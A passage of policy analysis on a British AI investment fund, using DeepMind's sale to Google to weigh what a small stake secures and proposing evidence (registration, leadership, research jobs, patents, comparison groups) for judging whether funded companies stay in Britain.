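The founders had more bargaining power than any small shareholder, because Google was mainly buying their team. They reportedly secured a promise that nobody would use their technology for weapons, as well as a board to oversee its ethics. They later spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. If the founders couldn't get that independence, a 5% shareholder would have had little chance of securing a permanent promise about Britain.

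DeepMind's team stayed in Britain, as the unit's chair, James Wise, points out. Former DeepMind researchers founded Ineffable Intelligence, and Isomorphic Labs grew out of DeepMind, so two of the fund's nine investments exist partly because of a foreign-owned laboratory. But Britain lost the profits and the control. When an American company owns Britain's most advanced AI laboratory, the government has to negotiate for access to the laboratory's work.

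A 5% stake would have recovered a small part of the profits but no control. It would not have changed where the company was based, which depended on where Hassabis and his colleagues wanted to work and whether Google would pay for them to work there.

### How to tell whether companies have stayed

The fund could start collecting better evidence now, while most of its companies are still small. It should record where each company's parent and headquarters are on the day it invests, because a company that already had an American parent or a Californian headquarters has not left Britain if it still has them in 2031.

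The number of British jobs can be misleading on its own. Suppose a company grows from 120 staff, 100 of them in Britain, to 1,000 staff, 300 of them in Britain. British jobs have tripled, but the British share has fallen from 83% to 30%. Ministers would quote the first figure and critics the second, so the fund should publish both. It should also publish a separate count of researchers and senior managers, because a company can keep a large sales office in London after its technical work has moved abroad.

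| Evidence | What would suggest the company is anchored | What would suggest it is leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The top company in the group is still British | A new foreign parent |
| Leadership | The chief executive and most senior managers work in Britain | They move, even if the official headquarters doesn't |
| Research jobs | The number in Britain grows, and most new technical jobs are there | Hiring continues abroad but stops in Britain |
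| Technology | British companies in the group own the patents and code | The group transfers them abroad |
| Sale | The buyer makes binding promises about research in Britain, and keeps them | The buyer closes or shrinks the British site within a few years |
| Crisis use | The state has tested that it can run the product without a foreign supplier | It would stop working if one foreign company or government withdrew |

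Most of this information is easy to collect. Companies already report their registration and main shareholders publicly, and the fund could ask for staff numbers by country once a year. A foreign sale should not automatically count as a failure. The fund should check what happened to the staff and research three and five years after the sale, once any promises have expired.

The evaluation would then need a comparison group, because many British startups stay without any public investment. If 35 of the fund's 45 companies were still in Britain after seven years, but four-fifths of similar companies had also stayed, the result would be no evidence that the fund had kept them there. The companies that the committee narrowly rejected would be a useful comparison. Evaluators could also study companies that got computing or contracts without selling shares. If those stayed just as often as the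 companies that sold shares, the practical help would probably be the reason they stayed, and the government would have to justify buying shares by their financial return.
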